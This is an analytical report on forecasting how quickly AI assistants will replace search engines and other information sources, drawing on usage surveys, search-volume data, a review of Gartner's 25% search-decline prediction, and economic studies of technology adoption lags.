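# Forecasting how fast AI assistants will replace older ways of finding information

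## What it would mean for AI to become the main source of information

An AI assistant is a conversational computer system that people open to ask it something. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are two of its main rivals. People now ask these assistants questions they once typed into a search engine, looked up in a reference work or asked someone they knew, and some use them to follow the news. Whether and when assistants become most people's main source of information matters to search engine companies and to publishers who depend on visits from readers. Forecasts are hard to compare, partly because "main source of information" can describe several different events.

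An information habit is a person's routine first step when they want to know something or follow the news, such as opening a search engine or switching on the evening bulletin. Surveys measure these habits by reach and by main source. Reach is the share of people who use a channel at all in a stated period, often a week. A main source is the channel a person names as most important or turns to first. The two measures can differ widely, even for an established medium. According to the *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), from the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute, 54% of people across 48 national markets get news from social media and video networks, but only 30% call them their main source. Search engines follow a similar pattern in the US. Reed's *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that seven in ten US adults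 get news from search at least sometimes, but relatively few prefer it. People often use it to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true.

Displacement occurs when use of a newer channel causes people to use an older one less. Growth in the newer channel alone does not establish displacement, because people can start using it without giving up the older one.

Besides assistants, people get information from embedded AI answers, which are AI-written answers that appear inside another service, such as the summary above a page of search results. An AI intermediary is an assistant or embedded answer that stands between a person and the original source.

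With these terms, the statement that AI will replace older habits of finding information can mean any of four things:

- most people use an AI assistant every week;
- most people use one every week to get information;
- most people name an assistant as their main source;
- use of older channels falls because people use assistants instead.

These outcomes would happen at different times, and need not happen in the order listed. For instance, search engines could lose a good part of their use to assistants while most people still named something other than an assistant as their main source of information.

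### Weekly use

An annual survey that began in 2024 gives the clearest series on weekly use. For *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026), the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people online in each of nine countries between 14 August and 28 September 2026. The countries were Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia, Finland and Norway did not take part in every wave, so the averages for 2024 to 2026 cover only the other six. The 2026 figures below for weekly use, information and news come from *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), an article by one of the three researchers. The earlier figures for weekly use come from the 2025 edition, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025).

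| Average of six countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an AI assistant weekly | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used one daily | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| Used AI to get information in the past week | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Used AI to get news in the past week | 3% | 6% | 9% |

By this measure, a slim majority of people in the six countries, 51% on average, now use an assistant every week. The American figure is 49%. Simon and his co-authors treat differences of two percentage points or less as too small to mean anything, so neither figure is clearly different from half. Another year of growth near the recent pace, which was 16 points and then 17, would make the majority clear.

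These findings cover nine countries, most of them rich, and only people YouGov could reach online, so they do not show when AI will become the main source of information worldwide. A second survey provides a check for the United States. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, polled 5,119 adults for Pew in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots, the surveys' usual word for AI assistants. About a quarter used them daily, and the other quarter used them several times a week or less. Some of that second group must use them less than once a week, so Pew's result implies that somewhat less than half of adults were weekly users in February, compared with 49% in the Reuters Institute survey about six months later. Growth between the surveys could explain the difference, and so could their samples, since Pew's panel represents all US adults, including those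 who do not use the internet.

ChatGPT has the largest audience of any single product. In the Pew survey, 44% of US adults said they used it, up from 34% a year earlier, although Pew changed the wording of its question between surveys. About a quarter used Gemini. Across the six countries of the Reuters Institute series, ChatGPT's weekly reach rose from 22% in 2025 to 34% in 2026. Weekly users use about two systems on average, so adding up the products' audiences counts many people twice.

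### Weekly use for information

Getting information is the most common use of AI assistants. In the week before the 2026 survey, 38% of people in the six countries used an assistant for this, still 12 points short of half. The figure for the United States was 35%.

In the table, the share of weekly users who had used AI to get information rose from about three in five in 2024 to three in four in 2026. The share who open an assistant every day also rose, from roughly two in five to more than half. So more people use assistants, and the typical user relies on them for more. But the share of weekly users who got news from AI stayed practically the same, at about one in six. Reach for news has tripled because the number of users has nearly tripled, with little sign that existing users are switching to AI for news. The news percentages are small and rounded, which makes this ratio less certain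 than the other two, but a large shift would still be visible.

"Getting information" also covers several activities, which compete with different older channels. When Simon and his co-authors asked for detail, 24% of people said they had used AI to research a topic, 18% to answer factual questions and 20% to get advice. A search engine or an encyclopaedia can answer a factual question, but people often get advice from a relative, a friend or a professional. No traffic statistics exist for those conversations, so some of what assistants replace will never be recorded as a loss.

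Surveys of news use disagree about the recent trend. The Digital News Report for 2026, published in June, found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% across its 48 markets, with most of the growth in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany saw no increase. But the six-country average, which includes three of those four, rose from 6% to 9%. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) also reports a clear rise in the United States. In a Pew survey from August 2026, 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025.

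Timing may explain part of the difference, because both surveys that found growth took place after the Digital News Report came out. The questions also differ. "At least sometimes" is a looser standard than "in the past week", and it includes people who turn to a chatbot for news only once or twice a month. Still, 65% of Americans told Pew that they never get news from a chatbot, down from 75% a year earlier.

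### Main source

Almost nobody names an assistant as their main source of news. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, puts the share at 1%. Haner also found that 1% of Americans prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. The two organisations used different samples and asked different questions, but both got a figure that is a small fraction of assistants' reach by any measure.

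Most people who get news from chatbots have added them to a range of sources they already used. In the Digital News Report, 54% of people use social media or video networks for news, and counting chatbots as well raises the total only to 56%. So of the 10% who get news from chatbots, only about two percentage points are people who don't also use social media or video for news. Chatbot use is also highest, at 18%, among the keenest followers of the news, who are the least likely to depend on any single channel. It is 7% among people who look at the news once a day.

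A person's main source of information could be the one they turn to first or the one they consider most important, and these may differ. Among people who use chatbots for news, 24% told the Reuters Institute that one of their reasons was that chatbots are the first place they go for most things, which comes close to the definition of an information habit. About a tenth of the population uses chatbots for news, so this group is only two or three people in a hundred. That is still more than the 1% who call a chatbot their main source of news, which suggests that some people's general habits have changed before their news habits.

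People have also been slowest to take up assistants for news, so the share for all information is probably higher than 1%, though it is difficult to say how much higher. In Bain's *Why Consumers Choose an AI Chatbot over a Search Engine* (2026), a survey of 1,500 American consumers, 56% said that they mostly or always used a search engine as their default tool for searching online. Bain is a consultancy, and its question leaves out people who would turn to television, a book or a friend. Within those limits, the result points the same way as the news surveys, since most respondents still turned first to a search engine in early 2026.

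### Displacement

People who use AI to get information say they now use other sources less. According to Simon, they report cutting back more on search engines than on news. Self-reports are weak evidence, since few people count their searches, but records of actual behaviour also show a drop in searching. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that people who took up chatbots searched as before for about five months, after which their searches fell to 21.7% below the earlier average.

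For the population as a whole, the change is smaller and harder to attribute. The Digital News Report finds that the share of people who use search as their main gateway to news is unchanged among older audiences and down three points among the under-35s. Older news sources have lost more of their audience. Since 2020, the reach of television news has fallen by 13 points to 52%, and the reach of news organisations' websites and apps has fallen by 12 points to 51%. These losses should not be credited to assistants, because the period begins two years before ChatGPT existed and the reach of chatbots for news is still only 10%. The audience did not simply move to social media and video networks either, since their reach has been largely stable over the same years. Part of the explanation is that people have lost interest in news. The share who are very or extremely interested has dropped by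 13 points since 2021, and some of the people who gave up television news did not replace it with anything.

Displacement is therefore the hardest of the four outcomes to put a date on. Researchers can measure weekly use and main source with a survey once they have settled on a question. Displacement requires an estimate of how much people would have used the older channel if assistants had never appeared, which surveys can't measure directly.

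An AI assistant can use a newspaper's article to answer a reader's question without sending the reader to the newspaper, so publishers can lose readers even if demand for their reporting stays the same. The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they clicked through to the original source. Only 4% of all respondents said they did so always or often from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. Most of that gap exists because only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, but fewer than half of those users regularly clicked through.

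### Why people use assistants

When Simon and his co-authors asked people why they use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and 56% chose being able to ask questions in ordinary language and follow them up. Although respondents could evidently choose more than one reason, only 21% said that they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources.

Of the people who had used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted what it told them. Trust in news from chatbots is much lower in the general population. The Digital News Report puts it at 20% overall, 44% among users and 17% among everyone else. It is unclear whether people who trust chatbots are more willing to try them, or whether people who try them come to trust them because the answers seem good enough. Seeing mistakes does not appear to put many users off, since 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew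 that they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

People's reasons for using assistants affect how a forecaster should expect use to grow. If people came for accuracy, use would tend to grow as the systems became more accurate, and a series of well-publicized errors could halt that growth. Since most come for speed and ease, assistants can keep gaining users even if their answers are no better than the alternatives, as long as they are quicker to get. Convenience is a less obvious reason to make assistants a main source, because a person may take their quick answers on small matters and go elsewhere when the answer is important. There is some evidence of this caution in how people read news, since chatbot users who click through to a news source are more likely than users of search or social media to do so to verify the information.

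In Pew's February survey, six in ten Americans who don't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using them, more than cited worries about privacy or accuracy. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to use one in the following twelve months, while 5% thought it highly likely and 16% somewhat likely. If all of that 21% started using chatbots, the share of American adults who use them would rise by about ten points, from a half to roughly three fifths. Most of the remaining non-users would have to change their minds before chatbot use could become universal.

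### Answers inside other services

Embedded AI answers can reach people who have not decided to use AI, because they appear in services people already use, in response to questions they would have asked anyway. In the 2026 survey by Simon and his co-authors, 57% of people said they had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine during the past week, compared with 38% who had gone to AI for information. Fewer had encountered AI summaries on their devices (25%) or in social media or messaging apps (21%).

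American figures are higher. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults in Pew's August survey see these summaries at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, that people may have become better at noticing them, or both. In the survey, 9% were unsure how often they see one.

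People who see an AI summary do not necessarily rely on it. In Pew's February survey, six in ten adults said they read AI summaries in search results, three in ten said they did not, and one in ten were unsure. The survey also found that about half of adults used no chatbot. Even if every chatbot user also read summaries, around one American adult in ten would be reading AI-written answers without using a chatbot. The true share is almost certainly larger, because some chatbot users probably do not read summaries.

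For people who see AI summaries in their search results, the pace of change depends on decisions inside a few companies. By March 2026 Google had introduced its AI Overviews in every market that the Digital News Report covers except France. It keeps them out of certain searches, especially those about breaking news. If Google lifted that restriction, the number of people who get news through an AI intermediary could jump within weeks, without any earlier trend in personal habits to signal it. Google could reverse the change just as quickly. Methods that forecast adoption from how individuals take up a new tool, one after another, are poorly suited to such changes.

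AI answers embedded in search results also make surveys of people's main sources harder to interpret. Someone who types a question into Google, reads the AI summary and closes the page has got the answer from AI, but will very probably tell a pollster that they turn to a search engine first. Some of the 56% in Bain's survey who default to search must be in this position, so AI could have a much larger role even if few people name assistants as their main source.

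AI-written answers at the top of search pages could either speed or slow the switch to assistants. People who get used to these answers may start opening an assistant instead. Or they may no longer have a reason to switch, because the summaries give them much of the speed that draws people to assistants. Bain leans toward the second view and describes AI overviews as helping search engines fight back. If Bain is right, the spread of AI answers would delay the day when most people turn first to an AI assistant. One forecaster could then put that day many years away, while another, who asked when most Americans would regularly see AI-written answers to their questions, could say that this had already happened.

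## Why measures of AI and search use disagree

On 19 February 2024 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2024) predicted that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026, and that search marketing would lose market share to AI chatbots and other virtual agents. Although 2026 has arrived, the forecast is hard to check because Gartner did not say which searches it meant, and the organisations that measure search and AI use count different things.

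### How Gartner arrived at 25%

Gartner gave no starting volume, region, type of device or data source. It did not define traditional search, and "by 2026" could mean the start or end of the year.

Alan Antin, the Gartner vice president who made the prediction, defended it the following month in an interview with Kantrowitz, in *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* He said the figure came from "internal debate" and that the first number proposed had been higher. People were making about 8 billion searches a day, so ChatGPT's 100 million users could not account for a fall of that size. His forecast relied on a change in how people reach the internet. There were more than 1.5 billion iPhones, and if Apple put an AI answer service on them, huge numbers of searches could move there without anyone downloading anything. Gartner's analysts assigned rough probabilities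 to such events and settled on 25%. Antin called the method "not tremendously scientific" and expected to update the number within a year.

Kantrowitz objected that ChatGPT's growth had levelled off and that Google was paying Apple $18 billion a year to remain the iPhone's default search engine. Kantrowitz added that a strong competitor usually slows an internet company's growth and rarely makes its traffic shrink by a quarter in two years. The AI partnership Apple formed in January 2026 was with Google.

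A second criticism came from Datos, which collects clickstream data, or records of the pages that panel members visit. Its *Predicted 25% Drop In Search Volume Remains Unclear* covers visits to four sites during 2023: Google, Bing, Yahoo and OpenAI. Google's share fell only from 91.5% to 90.7%. The typical visitor to OpenAI's site tried it a few times and then lost interest, while Google's users kept coming back. Datos concluded that 2026 was far too soon for a serious challenge to Google. That conclusion holds up better than the evidence of fading interest, since weekly use of AI assistants nearly tripled in the Reuters Institute's six countries between 2024 and 2026.

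### Google's count

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported its third-quarter results in late October 2026. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said that search queries had grown at their fastest year-on-year pace in five years and credited the company's investments in AI (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace*). He gave no growth rate, total or breakdown by product.

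Searches can grow quickly and still be below an earlier level. If they had fallen by 30% and then risen by 10%, they would still be 23% below where they started. But Search Engine Journal's *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both* reports that Google's Liz Reid spoke in May 2026 of record query volumes in the previous quarter. If that is right, people were making more Google searches in early 2026 than when Gartner made its forecast.

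Google has not explained what counts as a query in AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation instead of showing the usual page of links. The definition affects search counts because people use AI Mode differently from traditional search. *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* (Kanchwala) reports Pichai's statement that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones. One AI Mode query may therefore replace several short searches. People also ask follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) cites data from the web analytics company Similarweb showing that the average number of prompts per AI Mode session more than doubled between January and October.

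Suppose someone used to plan a holiday with five searches and now asks AI Mode one long question and six follow-ups to learn the same things. Google could count this as seven queries, a 40% rise, or as one, an 80% fall.

### What the desktop panels record

Outsiders have even less data on the use of AI assistants. Fishkin (2026), in *We Analyzed 118,000 ChatGPT Prompts from 12,000+ Users to Answer*, points out that Google and Bing tell advertisers how many searches a keyword gets, while the companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants release no comparable figures. Rand Fishkin runs SparkToro, a marketing research company that publishes a quarterly report with Datos on the behaviour of tens of millions of desktop users in the United States, the EU and the UK.

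Their report for the last quarter of 2025, which PPC Land (2026) summarises, appears to support Gartner. Google searches per user had fallen by nearly 20% in a year in the United States, but by only 2% to 3% in Europe. Fishkin suspected that AI answers were settling people's questions before they made a second or third search. Google launched AI Mode later in the EU than in the United States, which might explain some of the gap, but the panel data are not enough to confirm this.

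The American average went back up, from 95.3 searches in December to 102.5 in March 2026, and Fishkin wrote of "all-time highs in Google usage". That is hard to reconcile with the earlier report of a fall of nearly 20%. PPC Land gives a range of 92 to 104 searches a month for 2025, so if that range followed a fall that large, the average a year earlier must have been between about 115 and 130. Unless Datos changed its method, the March rebound made up only part of the loss.

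Even a lasting fall in searches per person would not contradict Alphabet's claim of growth, because the number of people searching may also change. If each person searches 20% less but the number of searchers grows by 25%, total searches stay the same. The Datos panel also doesn't cover phones, where Fishkin says about two-thirds of searches take place. If searches fell 20% on desktop computers and held steady on phones, the total would fall by less than 7%.

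The often-repeated finding that AI tools account for under 2% of desktop activity also comes from Datos and SparkToro. They have published several US figures, which are percentages with different denominators. The monthly and quarterly figures below come from PPC Land and its article on the following quarter. The last row comes from a study of 41 large websites that PPC Land (2026) also covered.

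| AI tools' share, US desktop | Period | Base |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77% | December 2025 | All desktop events, monthly series |
| 0.93% | March 2026 | All desktop events, monthly series |
| 1.65% | January to March 2026 | All desktop events, quarterly series |
| 3.2% | October to December 2025 | Searches and AI prompt sessions on 41 websites |

The monthly and quarterly series must count different things, although PPC Land describes both as shares of desktop events. The quarterly series gives an average of 1.65%, but the monthly share was rising and had reached only 0.93% by the end of that quarter. Comparing 1.65% with the earlier monthly figure of 0.77% would therefore wrongly suggest that AI use had doubled in one quarter. The growth rates also differ. The quarterly share rose by about 25% in a year, from 1.31%, while the monthly share more than doubled in 14 months.

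Shares of desktop events all look tiny partly because the total includes nearly everything people do in a browser. Even traditional search is only about 10% of events. The 41-website study gives a more useful comparison because it measures shares of searches. AI tools had 3.2%, against roughly 80% for traditional search engines, or about one AI session for every 25 traditional searches. The study counted a long conversation with ChatGPT as a single search, which understates AI use, but it also included requests to write code or make pictures, which few people would call searching.

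*AI Is Much Bigger*, which uses Similarweb's counts of mobile app sessions as well as web visits, puts AI sessions in late 2025 at 34% of the volume of search in the United States and 56% worldwide. The American ratio is more than eight times the one from the 41 websites. Much of the difference probably comes from including phones and from counting sessions regardless of what people did in them. Such comparisons may not continue for long. Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, describes an updated report on AI usage that no longer compares AI with search engines because the comparison cannot be made reliably.

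### Searches without clicks, and users in common

People arguing about whether AI is replacing search also often cite the share of searches that end without a click.

According to Search Engine Journal's summary of Datos' *State of Search Q2 2026*, 40% of American desktop searches in June led to a click on the open web, a record low, and 17.1% led to another Google property such as YouTube. The remaining 43% or so ended on the results page or led to another search. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a SparkToro study based on Similarweb data, which found that 68% of American searches between January and April ended without a click, up from about 60% in 2024. This study included the mobile web, used a different panel and did not count a follow-up Google search as a click. SparkToro warns against close comparison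 between years because its studies have used different data providers.

Neither figure is evidence for or against Gartner's forecast, because a search that ends without a click still counts toward Google's total number of searches.

The other statistic is the overlap between ChatGPT's users and Google's. According to Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?*, 95% of people who used ChatGPT in September 2025 also used Google. The share was still 95% in May 2026, although visits to AI platforms had grown by 70% in a year. Similarweb argues that the overlap would have fallen if people were replacing Google with ChatGPT, and concludes that they are using AI in addition to search.

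The 95% figure rules out a mass departure from Google but can't show much more, because a single Google search in the period is enough to count a person as a user. Someone who has moved nine questions in ten to ChatGPT but still uses Google to find a shop's opening hours is included in the 95%. In the 41-website study, Google reached 93% of all desktop devices in the EU and the UK, so an overlap of about 95% is close to what one would expect if using ChatGPT were unrelated to whether people used Google. Similarweb accepts that its measure cannot detect people moving particular kinds of question to AI. People can also search less without any fall in Google's reach. Search Engine Journal describes a Bocconi University study in which households with access to ChatGPT Search made about 9% fewer traditional searches while Google's reach held steady.

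The overlap is also far smaller as a share of Google's users. According to Similarweb data in Search Engine Land's *Nearly all ChatGPT users still rely on Google*, only 14.3% of Google's users visited ChatGPT in August 2025. Those people could search far less without much effect on Google's worldwide search total.

### Whether the forecast failed

The forecast failed if it is read in the ordinary way, as a claim that people would make a quarter fewer searches on search engines. No one has published search counts for both early 2024 and 2026, and Google has an interest in reporting growth, but the other evidence also suggests that searches did not fall that far. Traditional search made up 10.36% of American desktop events at the end of 2024 and 10.21% a year later. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's filing that clicks on Google's ads rose by 8% in the third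 quarter of 2026. Google's revenue from search and related products rose by 12% to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Advertising figures are indirect, since Google can change how many ads it shows, but a loss of one search in four would probably have shown up in at least one of these measures.

Gartner's forecast looks more accurate if "traditional" search means a results page with no AI-written answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports that AI Overviews appear on about 43% of searches in Similarweb's data and 48% in data from Semrush, another analytics company. Google made these summaries generally available only after Gartner's forecast. If the lower figure holds for Google as a whole, 57% of searches now return a page without a summary. For the number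 of such searches to have fallen by less than 25%, total searches would have had to grow by almost a third since early 2024. Google has not reported growth on that scale, so on this definition Gartner was probably right.

But Gartner's press release describes AI tools that replace queries people would have made on a search engine. A search with a summary above the links is still made on Google, so Gartner did not mean to count it. When Kantrowitz said that losing a quarter of its traffic would be a historic blow to Google, Antin answered with the example of AOL, an early gateway to the internet that lost its place to newer services. Antin did not suggest that Google's own AI answers would count towards the fall.

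In the interview, Antin supported a narrower definition of traditional search, agreeing that a search on Perplexity, which writes an answer and cites its sources, would count as replacing a traditional one. Google's AI Mode does much the same, so it should arguably be excluded from traditional search too. But excluding it doesn't make the forecast accurate either. Goodwin's figure for AI Mode is 6.8% of searches in October 2026. In the SparkToro study, only 0.34% of searches moved into AI Mode early in the year, and in the Datos panel it received 0.13% of American desktop visits in June. Even the highest of these figures is little more than a quarter of what Gartner predicted.

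The nearly 20% fall in searches per American user is closer to 25% than any other result on record, but it applies to one kind of device in one country and has partly reversed.

Gartner's second claim, that search marketing would lose market share to chatbots, is harder to judge. Similarweb found ads in 26% of US desktop chats with ChatGPT in June 2026, up from 14% a month earlier, so search could be losing share of advertising budgets while its revenue keeps growing.

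### Surveys of the same people

Surveys avoid the problem of counting queries, but their results also disagree. PPC Land (2026) reports results from Edison Research, which asks about 1,000 American adults at a time whether they have used any AI platform in the past week. Edison's figures are much higher than those from Pew and the Reuters Institute.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | What it measured | US adults |
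|---|---|---|---|
| Edison | 5–9 February | Used at least one AI platform in the past week | 52% |
| Pew | February | Use chatbots at all | 49% |
| Edison | 14–18 May | Used at least one AI platform in the past week | 65% |
| Reuters Institute | 14 August–28 September | Used an AI assistant in the past week | 49% |

Fast growth could explain why Edison's May figure is higher than Pew's February one, but not why Edison found more weekly users in February than Pew found users overall. That would be impossible if both surveys measured the same thing. The three-point gap could be sampling error, but Edison's figure should have been clearly lower, because some of Pew's users open a chatbot less than once a week. The survey dates also can't explain why the Reuters Institute found 49% in late summer, after Edison had found 65% in May.

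The products each survey covers are a better explanation. Edison tracks platforms by name, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, which are built into phones, search pages and office software. Pew asks about chatbots, and someone who clicks a Gemini button in a Google service may not think of it as a chatbot. The figures for single products fit this explanation. In February, 36% of adults told Edison that they had used ChatGPT in the past week, below the 44% who told Pew that they used it at all. For Gemini, the figure was about a quarter in both surveys, although Edison asked about the past week and Pew about any use. The disagreement seems to come mainly from AI built into other products.

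Edison's 13-point rise between February and May is too large to be chance, since the sampling error on the difference is about five points either way. Part of it may come from Edison adding Meta AI to the survey on 10 March. In May, 14% of adults said they had used Meta AI in the past week, and anyone who used only Meta AI would have counted as a non-user in February and a user in May. But most of the increase is probably real, because use of Gemini rose from 25% to 38% and ChatGPT from 36% to 43%, and both were in the survey throughout.

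Edison also separates personal from business use. In May, 63% had used AI for personal purposes and 33% for business. A worker whose employer has added Copilot to its email system may be a weekly user without having chosen to be one, and that kind of use is weak evidence of where the person looks for information.

### What a scorable forecast must specify

A forecast is scorable if two people who disagree about AI would still agree, when the time came, on whether it had come true. For the use of AI and search, that requires at least:

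- the quantity, such as total searches, searches per person, weekly reach or main source;
- a rule for AI inside other products, including follow-up questions in AI Mode and results pages with a summary;
- the population and devices it covers;
- a starting value and the date of that value;
- the day or period in which someone will take the final measurement;
- the organisation whose figures will decide the matter, and what happens if it changes its method or stops publishing;
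- a probability.

Gartner gave no probability for its forecast of a 25% fall, even though its analysts had used probabilities to reach that number. Without one, readers can't tell whether Gartner thought the fall nearly certain or only more likely than not, and a single miss should count much more heavily against a forecaster who was nearly certain.

Gartner could have predicted, with a stated probability, that Google searches per American desktop user in the Datos panel, excluding AI Mode, would be at least 25% lower in the last quarter of 2025 than in the last quarter of 2023. Datos published its report for the last quarter of 2025 on 28 January 2026, and anyone with both figures could have checked the forecast that day. Such a forecast covers only desktop searches in one country, while the claim that made news was about searching in general. A forecaster can cover more by making several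 narrow predictions, such as one for phones, one for Europe and one for the share of adults who name an assistant as the first place they look.

Antin's reasoning would also have fitted a conditional forecast that if Apple replaced Google with an AI answer service on the iPhone by a given date, search volume would fall by a quarter within a year. The forecast would then have gone untested because Apple partnered with Google, and readers would have known from the start that the 25% depended on Apple's decision.

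## Adoption lags of earlier technologies

One way to forecast how fast AI assistants will spread is to assume they will take about as long as earlier technologies did. Forecasters call those earlier technologies a reference class. The approach works only if they resemble AI assistants and the forecaster measures all of them from the same kind of starting point to the same kind of event. Forecasts about AI often don't meet the second condition. The best-known historical figures measure when a technology arrived in a country, which can be decades before most people there used it.

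### Estimating when a technology arrived

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the past two centuries and found an average of 45 years. The technologies include railways, telephones, cars, personal computers and the internet.

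Older studies measured the share of potential users who had adopted a technology, which typically follows an S-shaped curve over time. Few countries have records detailed enough to measure this. Comin and Hobijn used more widely available figures, such as the tonnage of a country's steamships or the number of its computers, and estimated when each technology arrived from how those figures grew.

One model of adoption lags assumes that a technology keeps improving through new versions. A country that has just adopted the technology has few versions in use, so each additional one adds a lot and use grows quickly. After several decades, another version makes little difference, and growth settles into a steady trend. If growth is slowing faster in one country than in another with a similar income, the model implies that the technology reached the first country more recently.

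A draft by Comin and Hobijn (2008) with the same title, in which the average lag is 47 years, sets out the equation they fitted:

m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − T) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + ε

Here m is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year t, y is the logarithm of the country's GDP, and y − l is the logarithm of its GDP per head. T is the year the technology arrived, so the lag is T minus the year of invention. The constant β₁ differs between countries, β₂ is a steady trend, β₃ scales the terms in the square brackets, and ε is the error. Comin and Hobijn set μ to 1.3 and α to 0.3 based on other economic data. In this equation, the use of a technology depends on the country's typical level of use, the size of its economy, a steady trend, its income per head and the time since the technology arrived.

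The arrival date T appears only in the term ln(t − T), which adds 0.3β₃/(t − T) to annual growth. That is 0.06β₃ five years after arrival and 0.006β₃ after fifty years. This tenfold drop bends the country's curve, and the position of the bend gives the arrival date.

Comin and Hobijn estimated β₂ and β₃ from American data, then held them fixed while fitting β₁ and T for each of the other countries. For steam and motor ships they took 1788, the year of the first American steamboat patent, as the date of invention. The American curve was already fairly flat in the early part of the data, which implied that the ships had arrived in 1813, a lag of 25 years. Argentina's curve was steeper and implied 1868, a lag of 80 years. Japan's was steeper still and implied 1901, a lag of 113 years. The estimate for Nigeria was 1959, a lag of 171 years.

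These dates are estimated by fitting a model, not observed directly. The method gave plausible and precise estimates for only 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs, and in most of the other cases it put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. Comin and Hobijn also required more than ten annual observations for each pair, so a series on AI assistants that began in 2023 could not qualify before 2033, and until then forecasters can only borrow lags from other technologies.

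### Arrival and intensity of use

A country that gets a technology late can still end up using more of it. By these estimates, steamships reached Japan 33 years after they reached Argentina, but Japan eventually had the larger fleet.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated separately when technologies arrived in each country and how intensively the country used them. On a graph of use over time, a longer lag before arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, while lower intensity shifts it down, leaving the country below the others even in the long run. For 25 technologies in 139 countries, they found an average lag of 42 years. The average country used the technologies about 47% as intensively as a group of 17 rich countries, which they call Western although it includes Japan.

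Economists distinguish the extensive margin, or how many people use a technology, from the intensive margin, or how much each of them uses it. Comin and Mestieri's measure of intensity reflects both the number of producers that use a technology and the amount each one uses. A technology can therefore have a short lag and still be far from majority use. The internet had the shortest average lag of the 25 technologies, at six years, but its intensity in the average country was 47% of the Western level.

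Technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in how intensively the two groups use them is wider for recent technologies than for those invented two centuries ago.

### Adding 15 years to 2022

The most recent estimates come from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), by WIPO researchers Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile networks. They found an average lag of 41 years. In their summary, the lag falls from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

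Adding the last figure, 15 years, to ChatGPT's 2022 release date is a flawed way to forecast when AI assistants will be most people's main source of information, for several reasons. The resulting forecast would be 2037.

The only technologies in the WIPO data that date from after 2000 are 3G and 4G mobile networks. Their average lags are seven and two years, or about five years when weighted by the number of countries. The 15-year figure may instead describe everything invented since 1950, for which the average lag is between 16 and 17 years.

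Fink and colleagues also fitted a trend to the lags, which a forecaster can extend to 2022:

ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

For an invention of 2022, the right-hand side is 4.350 − 2.242 = 2.108, which gives a lag of about eight years. A second trend, fitted only to inventions since 1990, gives about a year and a half. The study supports arrival dates from about 2024 to 2037, depending on which past technologies the forecaster uses.

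A more serious fault is that the lag measures when a technology arrives in a country, while the forecast is about when most people will use it. For 2G, 3G and 4G, the data count people who live where a network has coverage, whether or not they own a phone. For the other technologies, the data do measure use, but a technology still arrives long before most people use it. The WIPO data date the personal computer to 1973 and give it an average lag of 14 years. Someone in 1973 who had known that lag and made the same mistake would have forecast that most people would use a computer by 1987. But *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) notes that most American homes did not have one until about 20 years after the first mass-market model came out in 1981. The United States usually adopts technologies earlier than the average country, so the error would probably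 have been larger elsewhere.

A technology can reach majority use before it becomes people's main source of information. AI assistants are still far from being the main source, even in countries where about half of people use them every week.

The adoption lag, the time a technology takes to reach a country, is largely over for AI assistants. Fink and colleagues note that the United States accounted for more than 70% of the world's traffic to generative AI services at launch, but only about 25% a month later. The technology reached many countries within weeks because people could use it through a web browser. It is still uncertain how intensively people will use it, and the historical record on intensity is much less encouraging than the record on lags.

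### Comparing technologies at the same age

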